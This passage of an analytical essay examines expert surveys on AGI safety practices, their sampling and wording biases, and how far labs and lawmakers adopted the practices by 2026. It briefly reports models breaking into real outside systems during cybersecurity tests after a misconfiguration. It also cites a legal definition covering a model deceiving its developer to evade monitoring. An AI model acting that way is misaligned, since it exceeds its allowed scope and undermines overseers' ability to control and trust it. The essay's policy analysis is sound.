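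This shortfall probably had little effect on the headline percentages. If agreement with a measure were 30 points lower in industry than elsewhere, restoring industry to its original 17.2% share would lower the overall agreement rate by 0.093 × 30, or about three points. The correction could not exceed 9.3 points even if everyone in industry disagreed and everyone else agreed. But the correction is valid only if the six industry respondents are typical of the 46 or so who did not reply, and six people are too few to show what people in industry think.

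### The people nobody invited

Similar limits can't be calculated for experts left off the invitation list, because nobody knows how many there were. Suppose, generously, that 87 of the 92 people invited in 2023 supported audits. If the field had 120 leading experts and everyone left off the list was opposed, support among them would be about 73%. If it had 500, support would be about 17%.

Schuett and colleagues concede that they probably missed leading experts and that their list was likely biased towards people they knew. They argue that the field was small, so 92 people were a large part of it. This is a reasonable defence for AI safety and governance in early 2023, when few people worked on the governance of frontier developers and a researcher who did would have known many of the others.

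Selecting experts becomes circular if researchers identify the field by the people they already know. The selection also depends on where they draw the field's boundary. For the 2025 Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They found 272 qualified people willing to take part, three times as many as Schuett and colleagues had invited. The field had grown in the meantime, and the definition was also looser.

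Saeri and colleagues used nominations and a public form to reach beyond their own circle, but nominations tend to lead to people with similar interests, and a public form attracts volunteers. If all 163 traceable participants belong to the final panel, the other 109 came through the form or professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations and didn't respond.

The surveys also drew on some of the same people. Two of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named in Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey, Jessica Newman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are also listed as contributors to the 2025 study, many of whom were panellists. Most respondents in the earlier surveys are anonymous, so the full overlap is unknown. Agreement between two surveys is weaker confirmation when some of the same people answered both.

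### Who counts as an expert

The 2023 list leaned towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. Schuett and colleagues suggest that later surveys should add specialists in safety engineering, organisation studies and human-computer interaction, and people from dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These experts have seen audits and incident reporting in use for decades and would know more about how such systems fail, though they might well support audits too.

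Half of the 2023 respondents worked for frontier developers, but the published names suggest that they came from only a few companies. Twelve of the 33 named respondents worked for a frontier developer, 11 of them at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. None listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as an employer, although some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked there. The developers' employees were also chosen for their knowledge of safety and governance, so their answers are a poor guide to what product managers or chief executives would accept.

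Support for audits was almost the same across sectors, with mean agreement of 1.80 among lab staff and 1.82 among both academics and civil society, so the large share of lab staff among respondents does not explain it. A different mix of sectors would change the result more for a practice such as pausing, which lab staff supported less strongly.

The other studies used different criteria for choosing experts. For the OECD survey, Schuett, Choi and colleagues combined a network of policy advisers with outside researchers who had a median of 2,250 citations. The AI Impacts survey went to authors who had published in leading AI venues, and Mitchell objected that those venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. O'Donovan and colleagues accepted any author of a paper in any of four AI-related categories, including social scientists and people who only applied AI in another science.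 Thirty-two of their respondents said their job did not involve AI.

There is a good reason to define experts narrowly: someone who designs image-recognition systems may never have considered what an auditor needs to see, and has no special authority on the subject. But people often specialise in AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, so selecting for expertise also selects, to some extent, for opinion. The right choice depends on the question. Specialists are better placed to judge whether a dangerous capability evaluation would catch a dangerous model, while a broad sample gives a better idea of whether the profession would welcome a rule requiring such evaluations.

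### AI researchers at large

None of the broad surveys repeated the 2023 list of practices, so nobody knows how many ordinary AI researchers would support third-party audits or dangerous capability evaluations. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has the closest match. It surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and a strong majority thought that research institutions should review work for potential harms before publication, a practice that 98% of the specialists supported in 2023. A strong majority also wanted AI safety research to have priority. The researchers answered before ChatGPT was released, when safety rules would have placed very little burden on most of them.

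Two-thirds of respondents to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Almost all thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted creators to be able to opt out or to be asked first. Similar shares of academic and industry researchers (47% and 43%) thought companies should need explicit permission.

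Opinions on regulation depend on what the rule would cover. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts, like the American public, wanted more regulation. Researchers were much less supportive in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked about AI that might have experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, they supported safeguards by developers now (0.79) but were neutral on government regulation now (−0.09), while the public's mean on government regulation now was 0.81.

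Although the average was neutral, at least a quarter of the researchers disagreed with regulating now and at least a quarter agreed. On average, they were just as neutral about waiting until such systems exist or are about to (−0.10), but they firmly rejected never regulating them (−1.17). Some may have rated one date lower because they preferred the other. The subject is also unusual, and researchers who doubt that AI will ever have experiences could still want rules on weapons or cyberattacks. Even so, the preference for action by developers over action by the state resembles the 2023 results, in which safety restrictions had much more support than notifying a state body before deployment.

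The clearest conflict with the specialists is over open models. In 2023, 84% of the specialists surveyed agreed that developers should not release powerful models openly unless they can show that doing so is safe enough. Most of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source. A person could hold both views by favoring open release in general but requiring developers to show first that it is safe enough. O'Donovan and colleagues left "open-source" undefined, so some respondents may have been thinking of published code and others of downloadable weights. But the two groups seem to start from different presumptions, and a law that put the burden of proof on the developer would probably meet more resistance among researchers at large than the 2023 figure suggests.

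The broader group also has different priorities. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked people for their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were all more common. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the AI safety field's concern with long-term, speculative dangers.

That is fair as evidence of priorities, but a question about people's single greatest worry does not measure how likely they think the other outcomes are. Many of the AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Researchers may think a catastrophe is a real possibility and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which they can already see.

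## Whether the wording produced the agreement

Even a perfect sample might have agreed less in 2023 if Schuett and colleagues had worded their statements differently. Critics can suspect the wording because people tend to agree with questionnaire statements, many of these statements were too general to reject, and none mentioned the trade-offs of adopting a practice. The tendency to agree mostly distorts results for moderately popular practices, so it cannot explain the 98% support for audits, but the general wording and the missing trade-offs might.

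### The Unjournal's evaluations

The Unjournal published evaluations of the survey by two unnamed reviewers in May 2025. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns against treating abstract agreement as a sign of what people would accept in practice. The reviewer asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits "if they significantly delayed product releases" (quoted in Reinstein and Pacchiardi's summary of the reviews, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, 2025). None of the surveys on practices has included that question.

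The other reviewer worried that labs had been endorsing their own habits, since both some of the practices and about half of the respondents came from labs. The reviewer suggested that Schuett and colleagues should have stated their criteria for including a practice. (This second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest, according to Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*.)

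The survey's figures allow a rough test of this worry. Schuett and colleagues report that labs were already doing or working on pre-deployment risk assessment, dangerous capability evaluations, red teaming and the monitoring of deployed systems. If lab staff were only endorsing what their employers already did, they should have rated these four practices higher than outsiders did. But the mean scores average 1.84 for lab staff, 1.84 for academics and 1.80 for civil society. A weaker form of the worry remains, because companies tend to adopt practices that few people object to, and a list of such practices will appeal to almost everyone.

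The reviewers also objected to the survey's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management, saying it did not seem to follow from the results. The objection is fair. The answers show what experts want labs to do, but a claim that labs fall short also needs evidence of what labs do. Schuett and colleagues relied on the companies' public information for that evidence.

### The tendency to agree

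Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, give the example of someone who agrees that individuals are mainly to blame for crime and also that social conditions are mainly to blame. People may acquiesce to be polite, to defer to the researcher, or to avoid the effort of thinking. In experiments where people had to guess the answer to a statement they could not see, they guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree".

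Krosnick and Presser summarise several ways of measuring the effect:

- In 10 studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite.
- In seven studies, an average of 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both.
- In eight studies, 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when the question offered them two competing views.

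They put the overall effect at about 10%.

*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023) reports more recent experiments, which randomly gave people in the United States and China either the original or a reversed version of 53 questions. On 52 of them, more people endorsed the original claim when they could do so by agreeing. One American question, like the statements about AI, concerned what somebody should do. On that question, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the result even if they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed with the reversed claim that candidates need not accept it.

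The size of the effect depends heavily on who answers. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed part of this experiment and found an average gap of about 15 percentage points between the two versions. When they repeated it in August 2025, the gap was 12 points on the same online platform but only 5 on a panel with more careful respondents. They attribute much of the difference to inattentive and fraudulent participants.

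The AI surveys should be closer to the careful panel, since researchers invited most of the experts by name. Krosnick and Presser also report that acquiescence is most common among people with less education, although Cruz and colleagues found no link with education in their better panel. But tired respondents acquiesce more, and the 2023 respondents rated up to 50 statements at less than 15 seconds each.

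All 50 of those statements favoured the practice. Even for statements about what labs should not do, such as release powerful models openly, agreeing meant favouring more caution. Counting how often people agree therefore cannot separate a respondent who would agree with anything from one who sincerely supports every practice. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) measures acquiescence as the share of people who answer "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions. A similar rule would probably flag most of the 2023 respondents, who agreed with 86% of the statements they rated, but they may have sincerely supported the practices.

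### A model of blind agreement

A simple model shows how much difference acquiescence could make. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents agree with anything, and that the rest agree with a particular practice at a rate *s*. The survey will then show an agreement rate of

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*

If *a* is 0.3 and the observed rate is 98%, then *s* is (0.98 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7, or 97%. If the observed rate is 60%, *s* is (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7, or 43%. The same amount of blind agreement raises the first result by about one percentage point but turns a minority into a majority in the second.

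This happens because blind agreement hides a fixed proportion of the dissent, so if almost no one visibly dissents, little dissent can be hidden. If *a* were 0.3, about 15 of the 51 people would agree with anything. Fifty of the 51 supported audits, so 35 of the other 36 must also have supported them.

The table applies the formula to four practices from the 2023 survey. The values of 5% and 15% for *a* match the smallest and largest gaps that Cruz and colleagues report, while 30% is deliberately high. "I don't know" answers count as not agreeing.

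| Practice | Observed agreement | *s* if *a* = 5% | *s* if *a* = 15% | *s* if *a* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Registering large training runs with a state body | 78% | 77% | 75% | 69% |
| Scrutiny by researchers from other labs | 59% | 57% | 52% | 41% |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 42% | 39% | 32% | 17% |

Only 16 of 38 people agreed with the least popular practice, which was for labs to notify one another before deploying a model. Anyone who agrees with everything must be among those 16, so *a* was at most 42% among the 38. Even if *a* was that high, 97% of the remaining respondents would have supported audits.

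In other surveys in the same format, the largest share of respondents who could have agreed with everything is lower. In 2024, only 16% agreed that unlearning techniques would reduce harm to democracy, so at most 16% can have agreed with everything. On average, respondents to the OECD survey disagreed that AI companies alone should set thresholds. Their mean response was −1.43, so at most 19% can have agreed, even if everyone else strongly disagreed.

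#### Where the model fails

Someone may think carefully about audits and then tick "somewhat agree" for an unfamiliar practice, but the model assumes that the same people agree blindly with every statement. If they don't, the value of *a* varies between statements, and a ceiling taken from one would not apply to the others. Krosnick and Presser report that people acquiesce more when questions are difficult, so the effect is likely to be larger for a practice such as enterprise risk management than for audits, which would again distort the middling results most.

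The model also leaves out degrees of agreement. A polite respondent might move from "neither" to "somewhat agree", or from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree". The second change would raise the mean without affecting the agreement rate. However, few people can have ticked the same box for every statement, because only three of 51 respondents "somewhat agreed" with pre-deployment risk assessment and only four of 38 "strongly agreed" with notifying other labs.

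A more serious gap is that *s* describes only the people who answered sincerely, so the blind agreers' real views remain unknown. If they made up 30% of the sample and all secretly opposed audits, true support would be 68%, not 97%. Hill and Roberts suggest correcting for the bias by taking the midpoint between the results for the original and reversed wordings, which gives 66% for the statement about accepting election results. The model gives 72% among sincere respondents (52 ÷ 72). The midpoint is lower because it counts only half of the blind agreers as real supporters. Hill and Roberts acknowledge that their correction assumes, without testing it, that the bias is equally strong in both directions.

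It would still be strange if the people who agreed blindly all opposed audits when almost everyone else supported them. Acquiescence is therefore a poor explanation for the near-unanimous results, though it is a reasonable objection to treating 59% as a majority in favour. Better explanations for the 98% are that the statements were easy to accept or that the sample was like-minded. The model cannot distinguish between these, because either would produce a high *s*.

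### Statements that are hard to reject

Reversing a statement is one way to test how much it commits people to. "AGI labs should implement state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques" becomes a recommendation to use outdated ones, which hardly anyone would defend. The statement on audits becomes a claim that labs may deploy powerful models without an outside examination, which a reasonable person could believe, for instance if they doubt that competent auditors exist. Agreement on audits is therefore more informative, even though each statement had an agreement rate above 95%.

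There is some evidence that abstract wording hides disagreement among experts. Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the question formulation in Delphi‐like surveys*, analysed 32,000 observations and found that abstract language reduced the variation between panellists' answers. The data came from 33 Delphi studies with almost 2,000 experts, according to Steinbeis-SIBE's *Meta study on the Delphi method published*. But abstract language also made the answers less extreme, whereas 84% of the 2023 respondents chose the most extreme answer on audits. This suggests that vague wording alone would have clustered the answers around mild approval, though the comparison is loose because the Delphi studies were about possible futures and not about what companies should do.

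The ranking of the practices also suggests that vagueness was not the main source of support. One of the vaguest statements was that labs should accept more outside scrutiny as their models become more capable. Schuett and colleagues themselves write that it is unclear what exactly this would entail. Its mean was 1.58, lower than those of the more specific statements on audits (1.80) and red teaming (1.76).

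#### The missing costs

Mentioning a policy's downside can greatly reduce support for it. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a January 2003 poll in which 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question included the possibility of thousands of casualties among US forces, only 43% did.

Nobody knows whether support for audits would fall as far. A war does much more harm than a delayed product, and AI experts have probably thought about delays already, while some members of the public may not have considered casualties until they came up in the question. Some obviously expensive practices also had strong support in 2023, with 92% supporting a pause in training dangerous models and 88% supporting security strong enough to keep out a nation state. But respondents could have imagined a pause of two weeks or two years, and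 only the two-week pause would be easy for a company to accept.

A question that mentions only the drawbacks can mislead in the opposite direction. The second version of the Iraq question described the possible casualties but not what the war might achieve. A fair question about audits would describe both the delay and what the auditors might find.

### One name for several practices

Experts may also agree on a term while disagreeing about what it means. The MIT AI Risk Initiative compared 13 documents that recommend ways to reduce AI risk, including the reports of the 2023 and 2024 surveys. It found that the documents used "red teaming" and "risk management" to refer to different actions, by different people, that reduce risk in different ways. Red teaming could involve many methods and kinds of threat, and there was little consensus on who should do it.

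The 2023 statement was that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models, so respondents knew who would do the work and when. It did not specify what the red team should look for, how long it should have, whether it could test the model without its safeguards, or what should happen if it succeeded. One respondent might have pictured a dozen contractors spending a week trying to make a chatbot produce offensive text, while another might have pictured biologists spending three months testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

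In computer security, a red team usually attacks an organisation's systems, not only its products. One respondent suggested adding simulated cyberattacks on labs to the list of practices, and so presumably thought the statement on red teaming did not cover them. A security specialist could have assumed that it did.

This kind of ambiguity can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the respondents have one version of red teaming in mind and half have another. In each group, 98% support their own version and 60% support the other. If a survey uses only the general term, 98% of respondents will support it, but if it describes either version, support will fall to 79%, the average of the two rates. A regulator who has to write one version into law would have only the lower level of support.

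Unfamiliar terms can instead lower the agreement rate, as the many "I don't know" answers on enterprise risk management suggest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative adds that the meaning of "risk management" is unsettled, since only some of the documents include governance or monitoring in it.

### Better questions

In a comment on the evaluations, Reinstein called for a follow-up survey that takes sample selection and question design more seriously. The table shows the original question about audits and some illustrations of how researchers could reword it.

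| Design | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Original statement | AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models. |
| Reversed statement | Developers should be free to deploy powerful models without a third-party audit. |
| Rating of importance | How important is a third-party audit before deployment, from "not at all" to "essential"? |
| Best-worst choice | Which of these five practices is the most important, and which is the least? |
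| Stated cost | Developers should commission an audit even if it delays each release by three months. |
| Specific wording | An accredited auditor should have six weeks to test the model and the power to block its release. |

Reversed statements would measure acquiescence directly if researchers gave each version to a random half of the sample. In the model, people who agree with anything support audits under the original wording and oppose them under the reversed one, so the gap between the two results equals *a*. Krosnick and Presser warn that reversals are hard to write well. A reversed statement must be as strong as the original, and people make mistakes when they have to disagree with a statement containing "not". Wordings such as "free to deploy" avoid the second problem.

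Krosnick and Presser would rather drop the agree/disagree format altogether. It requires respondents to decide how important audits are and then translate that judgement into a level of agreement. Asking about importance removes the second step. Saris and Krosnick (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, call answer options that fit the subject "construct-specific". According to Krosnick and Presser, scales that display the full range of possible views are more reliable and valid than agree/disagree questions. However, respondents could still call every practice essential, because an importance scale would not make them choose between practices.

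Best-worst choices prevent this. Respondents see a small set of practices, pick the most and least important, and repeat the task with other sets. The top-ten lists in the 2024 survey also forced people to choose, but respondents had to compare 27 measures at once, and the lists didn't show how they ranked the ten they chose. With sets of five, each respondent could see all 50 practices from the 2023 survey once in 10 rounds. But the results would show only relative importance. One practice would come first even if all 50 were useless, so researchers would also need to keep some ordinary ratings.

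Researchers could answer The Unjournal reviewer's question by stating a practice's drawbacks in the survey. For example, they could tell some respondents that an audit would delay a release by two weeks, others three months and others a year, then compare support across the groups. The case for requiring a practice by law is much stronger if experts still support it at a year's delay than if they stop supporting it at two weeks. The answers would still be hypothetical, since respondents would not bear the delay themselves.

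Random assignment could also show how much the general wording contributed to the agreement. Schuett and colleagues defended abstract statements partly by arguing that one survey could not cover both principles and details. But if half of the respondents saw the original statement on audits and half saw a specific one, no respondent would have to rate more statements than before. It would be best to add one detail at a time, because if support fell when a statement gave auditors both six weeks and the power to block a release, nobody could tell which detail had lowered it.

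These experiments need more people than most of the expert surveys have had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 50% on a single practice, researchers would need almost 400 people for each version of the question. For a fall as large as the one in the Iraq poll, they would need only about 60 for each. The OECD survey, with 166 respondents, could have detected a fall that large, but the 2023 survey, with 51, probably could not.

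## What companies and lawmakers did with the agreed practices

By late 2026, companies and lawmakers had had three and a half years to act on the 2023 survey. Schuett and colleagues had described four steps by which a practice might become law: companies experiment with different ways of governing themselves, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and lawmakers write the standards into law. They hoped the survey would mainly help best practices emerge, and acknowledged that the steps often happen in parallel.

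Eight of the survey's statements, ranging from the most popular to the second least popular, allow a rough test of this model. If expert support helps a practice become law, the most popular ones should have advanced furthest. Lawmakers took up several of the eight, but not in order of popularity. Notifying a government before release was among the least popular practices in 2023, but the EU's system now includes it. California removed third-party audits from its bill, even though they were among the most popular.

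### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code describes one way to fulfil them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the safety chapter of this *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act. The European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

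The text of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They must identify and analyse the risks, then decide whether those risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them.

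California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The main duties apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

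SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company. For example, a developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds, but the law does not specify their level. A company that makes modest promises can therefore comply more easily.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to her announcement, the law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties she announced do not include compulsory audits or pauses. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

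The table compares the eight statements with the EU Code and SB 53. M is the mean agreement in 2023.

| Practice | M | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.90 | Full assessment before a model goes on the market | Company follows its own framework and publishes a summary |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | Evaluations throughout a model's life | Company describes its own thresholds and tests |
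| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | External evaluators, with two exemptions | Company describes its use of third parties and discloses their role |
| Reporting safety incidents | 1.72 | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Pausing training of dangerous models | 1.61 | More safeguards if risk is unacceptable | No duty to pause |
| Treating internal deployments like external ones | 0.97 | Lighter evaluations during development | Regular summaries of internal-use risks to the state |
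| Notifying a state body before deployment | 0.90 | Report to the EU's AI Office before release | Public report by the time of release |
| Avoiding jumps in capabilities | 0.64 | No limit | No limit |

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

Companies' practices can differ from what the law requires. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, collects public documents and sends the companies a questionnaire. Seven experts then review the evidence and grade each company in each domain, from A (4 points) to F (0). They use absolute standards, so every company could fail.

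The institute averages the experts' grades. For example, a B, a C and an F (3, 2 and 0 points) would average about 1.7, a little below a C. Each grader decides how much to weight each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell which facts produced a grade or whether the graders disagreed.

The index is also not fully independent of the 2023 survey, because two of its seven graders, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, were named respondents to that survey. Low grades partly reflect how far companies fall short of what specialists in this field already wanted. The index's written findings are more useful here than its grades because outsiders can check many of them against the companies' documents.

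In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led five of the six domains, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. No company scored above a C- for "existential safety".

### Risk assessment and capability evaluations

The two most popular practices of 2023 have come closest to following the four-step model. In SB 53, California's lawmakers built on what companies already did. The legislature writes in the bill's opening findings that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough, so the state needed to make reporting compulsory.

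But they largely skipped the third step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that most risk management standards for AI were written for narrow systems, before frontier models arrived. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, although few of those standards suit their models.

The law has also influenced company practice, the reverse of the order in the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The other four companies had not published a full framework.

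A published framework does not guarantee that test results affect a company's decisions. The index found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to its deployment decisions. Google DeepMind had one of the more developed frameworks, but outsiders could not tell which internal body could stop a deployment without senior executives' agreement. The 2023 statements on risk assessment and evaluations covered only whether companies carry them out, so a company could satisfy both and still release a model that had failed.

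### Third-party audits

Audits had almost as much support as risk assessment in 2023 but have made less progress in law. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law instead requires companies to describe how they use third parties and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none could comply by disclosing that.

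The EU went further. The first draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final version keeps external evaluation but, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, exempts a company if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

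Even when companies invite outsiders in, the scrutiny is often limited. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers who gave evaluators more access could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more non-public material and examine risks across the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer. The team believes the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

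The 98% agreement in 2023 could have referred to any of these levels. A company that commissions a few weeks of outside testing has arguably followed the statement, although many respondents may have had something closer to a financial audit in mind. Anthropic's framework includes commitments to third-party audits, which count in its favour in the index. But the index's graders found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

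### Incident reporting

In 2023, respondents supported reporting accidents and near misses to governments and to other labs. Lawmakers have adopted the reporting of accidents to governments. Signatories of the EU Code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause.

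California's definition of a critical safety incident excludes most near misses. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. By comparison, aviation safety systems, which experts in the 2024 survey held up as an example, get much of their information from events in which nobody was hurt.

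Other developers will also learn little from California's system. Companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from public records law. The office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The federal government was at an earlier stage. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a new federal task force on AI assigned an official in October to establish incident reporting mechanisms.

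### Internal use and the incidents of 2026

Under the 2023 statement on internal deployment, labs should assess a model's risks before using it themselves, for example to write code, as they would before releasing it. Only 28% of respondents strongly agreed, compared with 92% for risk assessment before deployment in general. Events in 2026 suggest that support for the two should have been closer.

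That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken into outsiders' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, not during use by customers. In four cases that Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. An assessment just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-ins.

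Even a company that followed the 2023 statement might not have prevented the incidents, because the statement applies to deployment and a test may not count as one. The incidents happened during the kind of evaluation that 98% of respondents had supported. A dangerous capability evaluation can cause harm if the testers give a model powerful tools and fail to isolate it, so the evaluation also needs a risk assessment.

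The law only partly covers this stage. SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. But it probably would not require them to report a break-in that injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Signatories of the EU Code evaluate models during development, but they need not complete a full assessment until shortly before a model goes on the market, unless earlier evaluations give them reason to do so sooner.

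Companies were also behind on this practice. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before a model enters broad internal use. It credited Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the summer's incidents.

### Pausing

Companies have moved further from the experts' position on pausing than on any other practice. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached a red line. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did.

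The 2023 statement on pausing, which 92% supported, made no exception for cases where a competitor continues. The companies argue that one developer's pause achieves little if a less careful rival carries on, an argument that participants in the 2023 workshop had anticipated.

The argument is stronger against a pause meant only to slow the whole field than against withholding a particular dangerous model. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, withholding it keeps it from being used that way, whatever competitors do. The benefit is smaller if competitors sell an equally capable model, but it disappears only if their model is just as easy to misuse. A company that makes every pause conditional on what its rivals do gives up the protection that both kinds of pause offer.

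Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 would have stopped Anthropic from changing its policy. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code is stricter in principle, since a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and reassess the risk, but the signatory judges the risk by criteria it wrote itself.

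The retreat shows that support for a pause in principle was a poor guide to what companies would still promise once a pause seemed more likely to hurt them. It is not evidence that the experts changed their minds, because no survey has repeated the question. David Krueger, one of the index's graders, welcomed recent moves by chief executives towards a coordinated slowdown, in which no company would have to act alone. But a company that waits for coordination may have to decide what to do about a dangerous model before any agreement exists.

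### Notifying governments

Notifying a state body before deployment scored low in 2023, but it has advanced further in the EU than most of the other seven practices. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories of the Code must report a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, before placing the model on the market.

The US had no comparable general rule, but its government still became involved before release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models over concerns about their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

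Adoption probably differs from expert support because governments want this information for themselves, and they can demand notification even if companies and experts aren't keen on it. An audit requirement, by contrast, depends on an industry of qualified auditors, which governments cannot create just by passing a law.

### Limits on capability

In 2023, the statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones had the second-lowest mean agreement, and 16.2% of respondents disagreed with it, more than with any other statement. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal, that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,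 November 2026).

The two ideas overlap but differ. The 2023 statement compares a new model with existing models, so a company could follow it by taking many small steps and still build a model far beyond human ability. OpenAI's limits would compare models with people, and would allow a large jump that stayed below the next limit. The 2023 statement also makes no exception for a company that could show its model was safe, which may have discouraged some respondents from agreeing with it.

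The proposal also requires deciding what to measure, which experts found difficult with thresholds in the OECD survey. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. By early December the idea was still a proposal from one company's leaders, and no law contained anything like it.

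### Missing consensus and missing implementation

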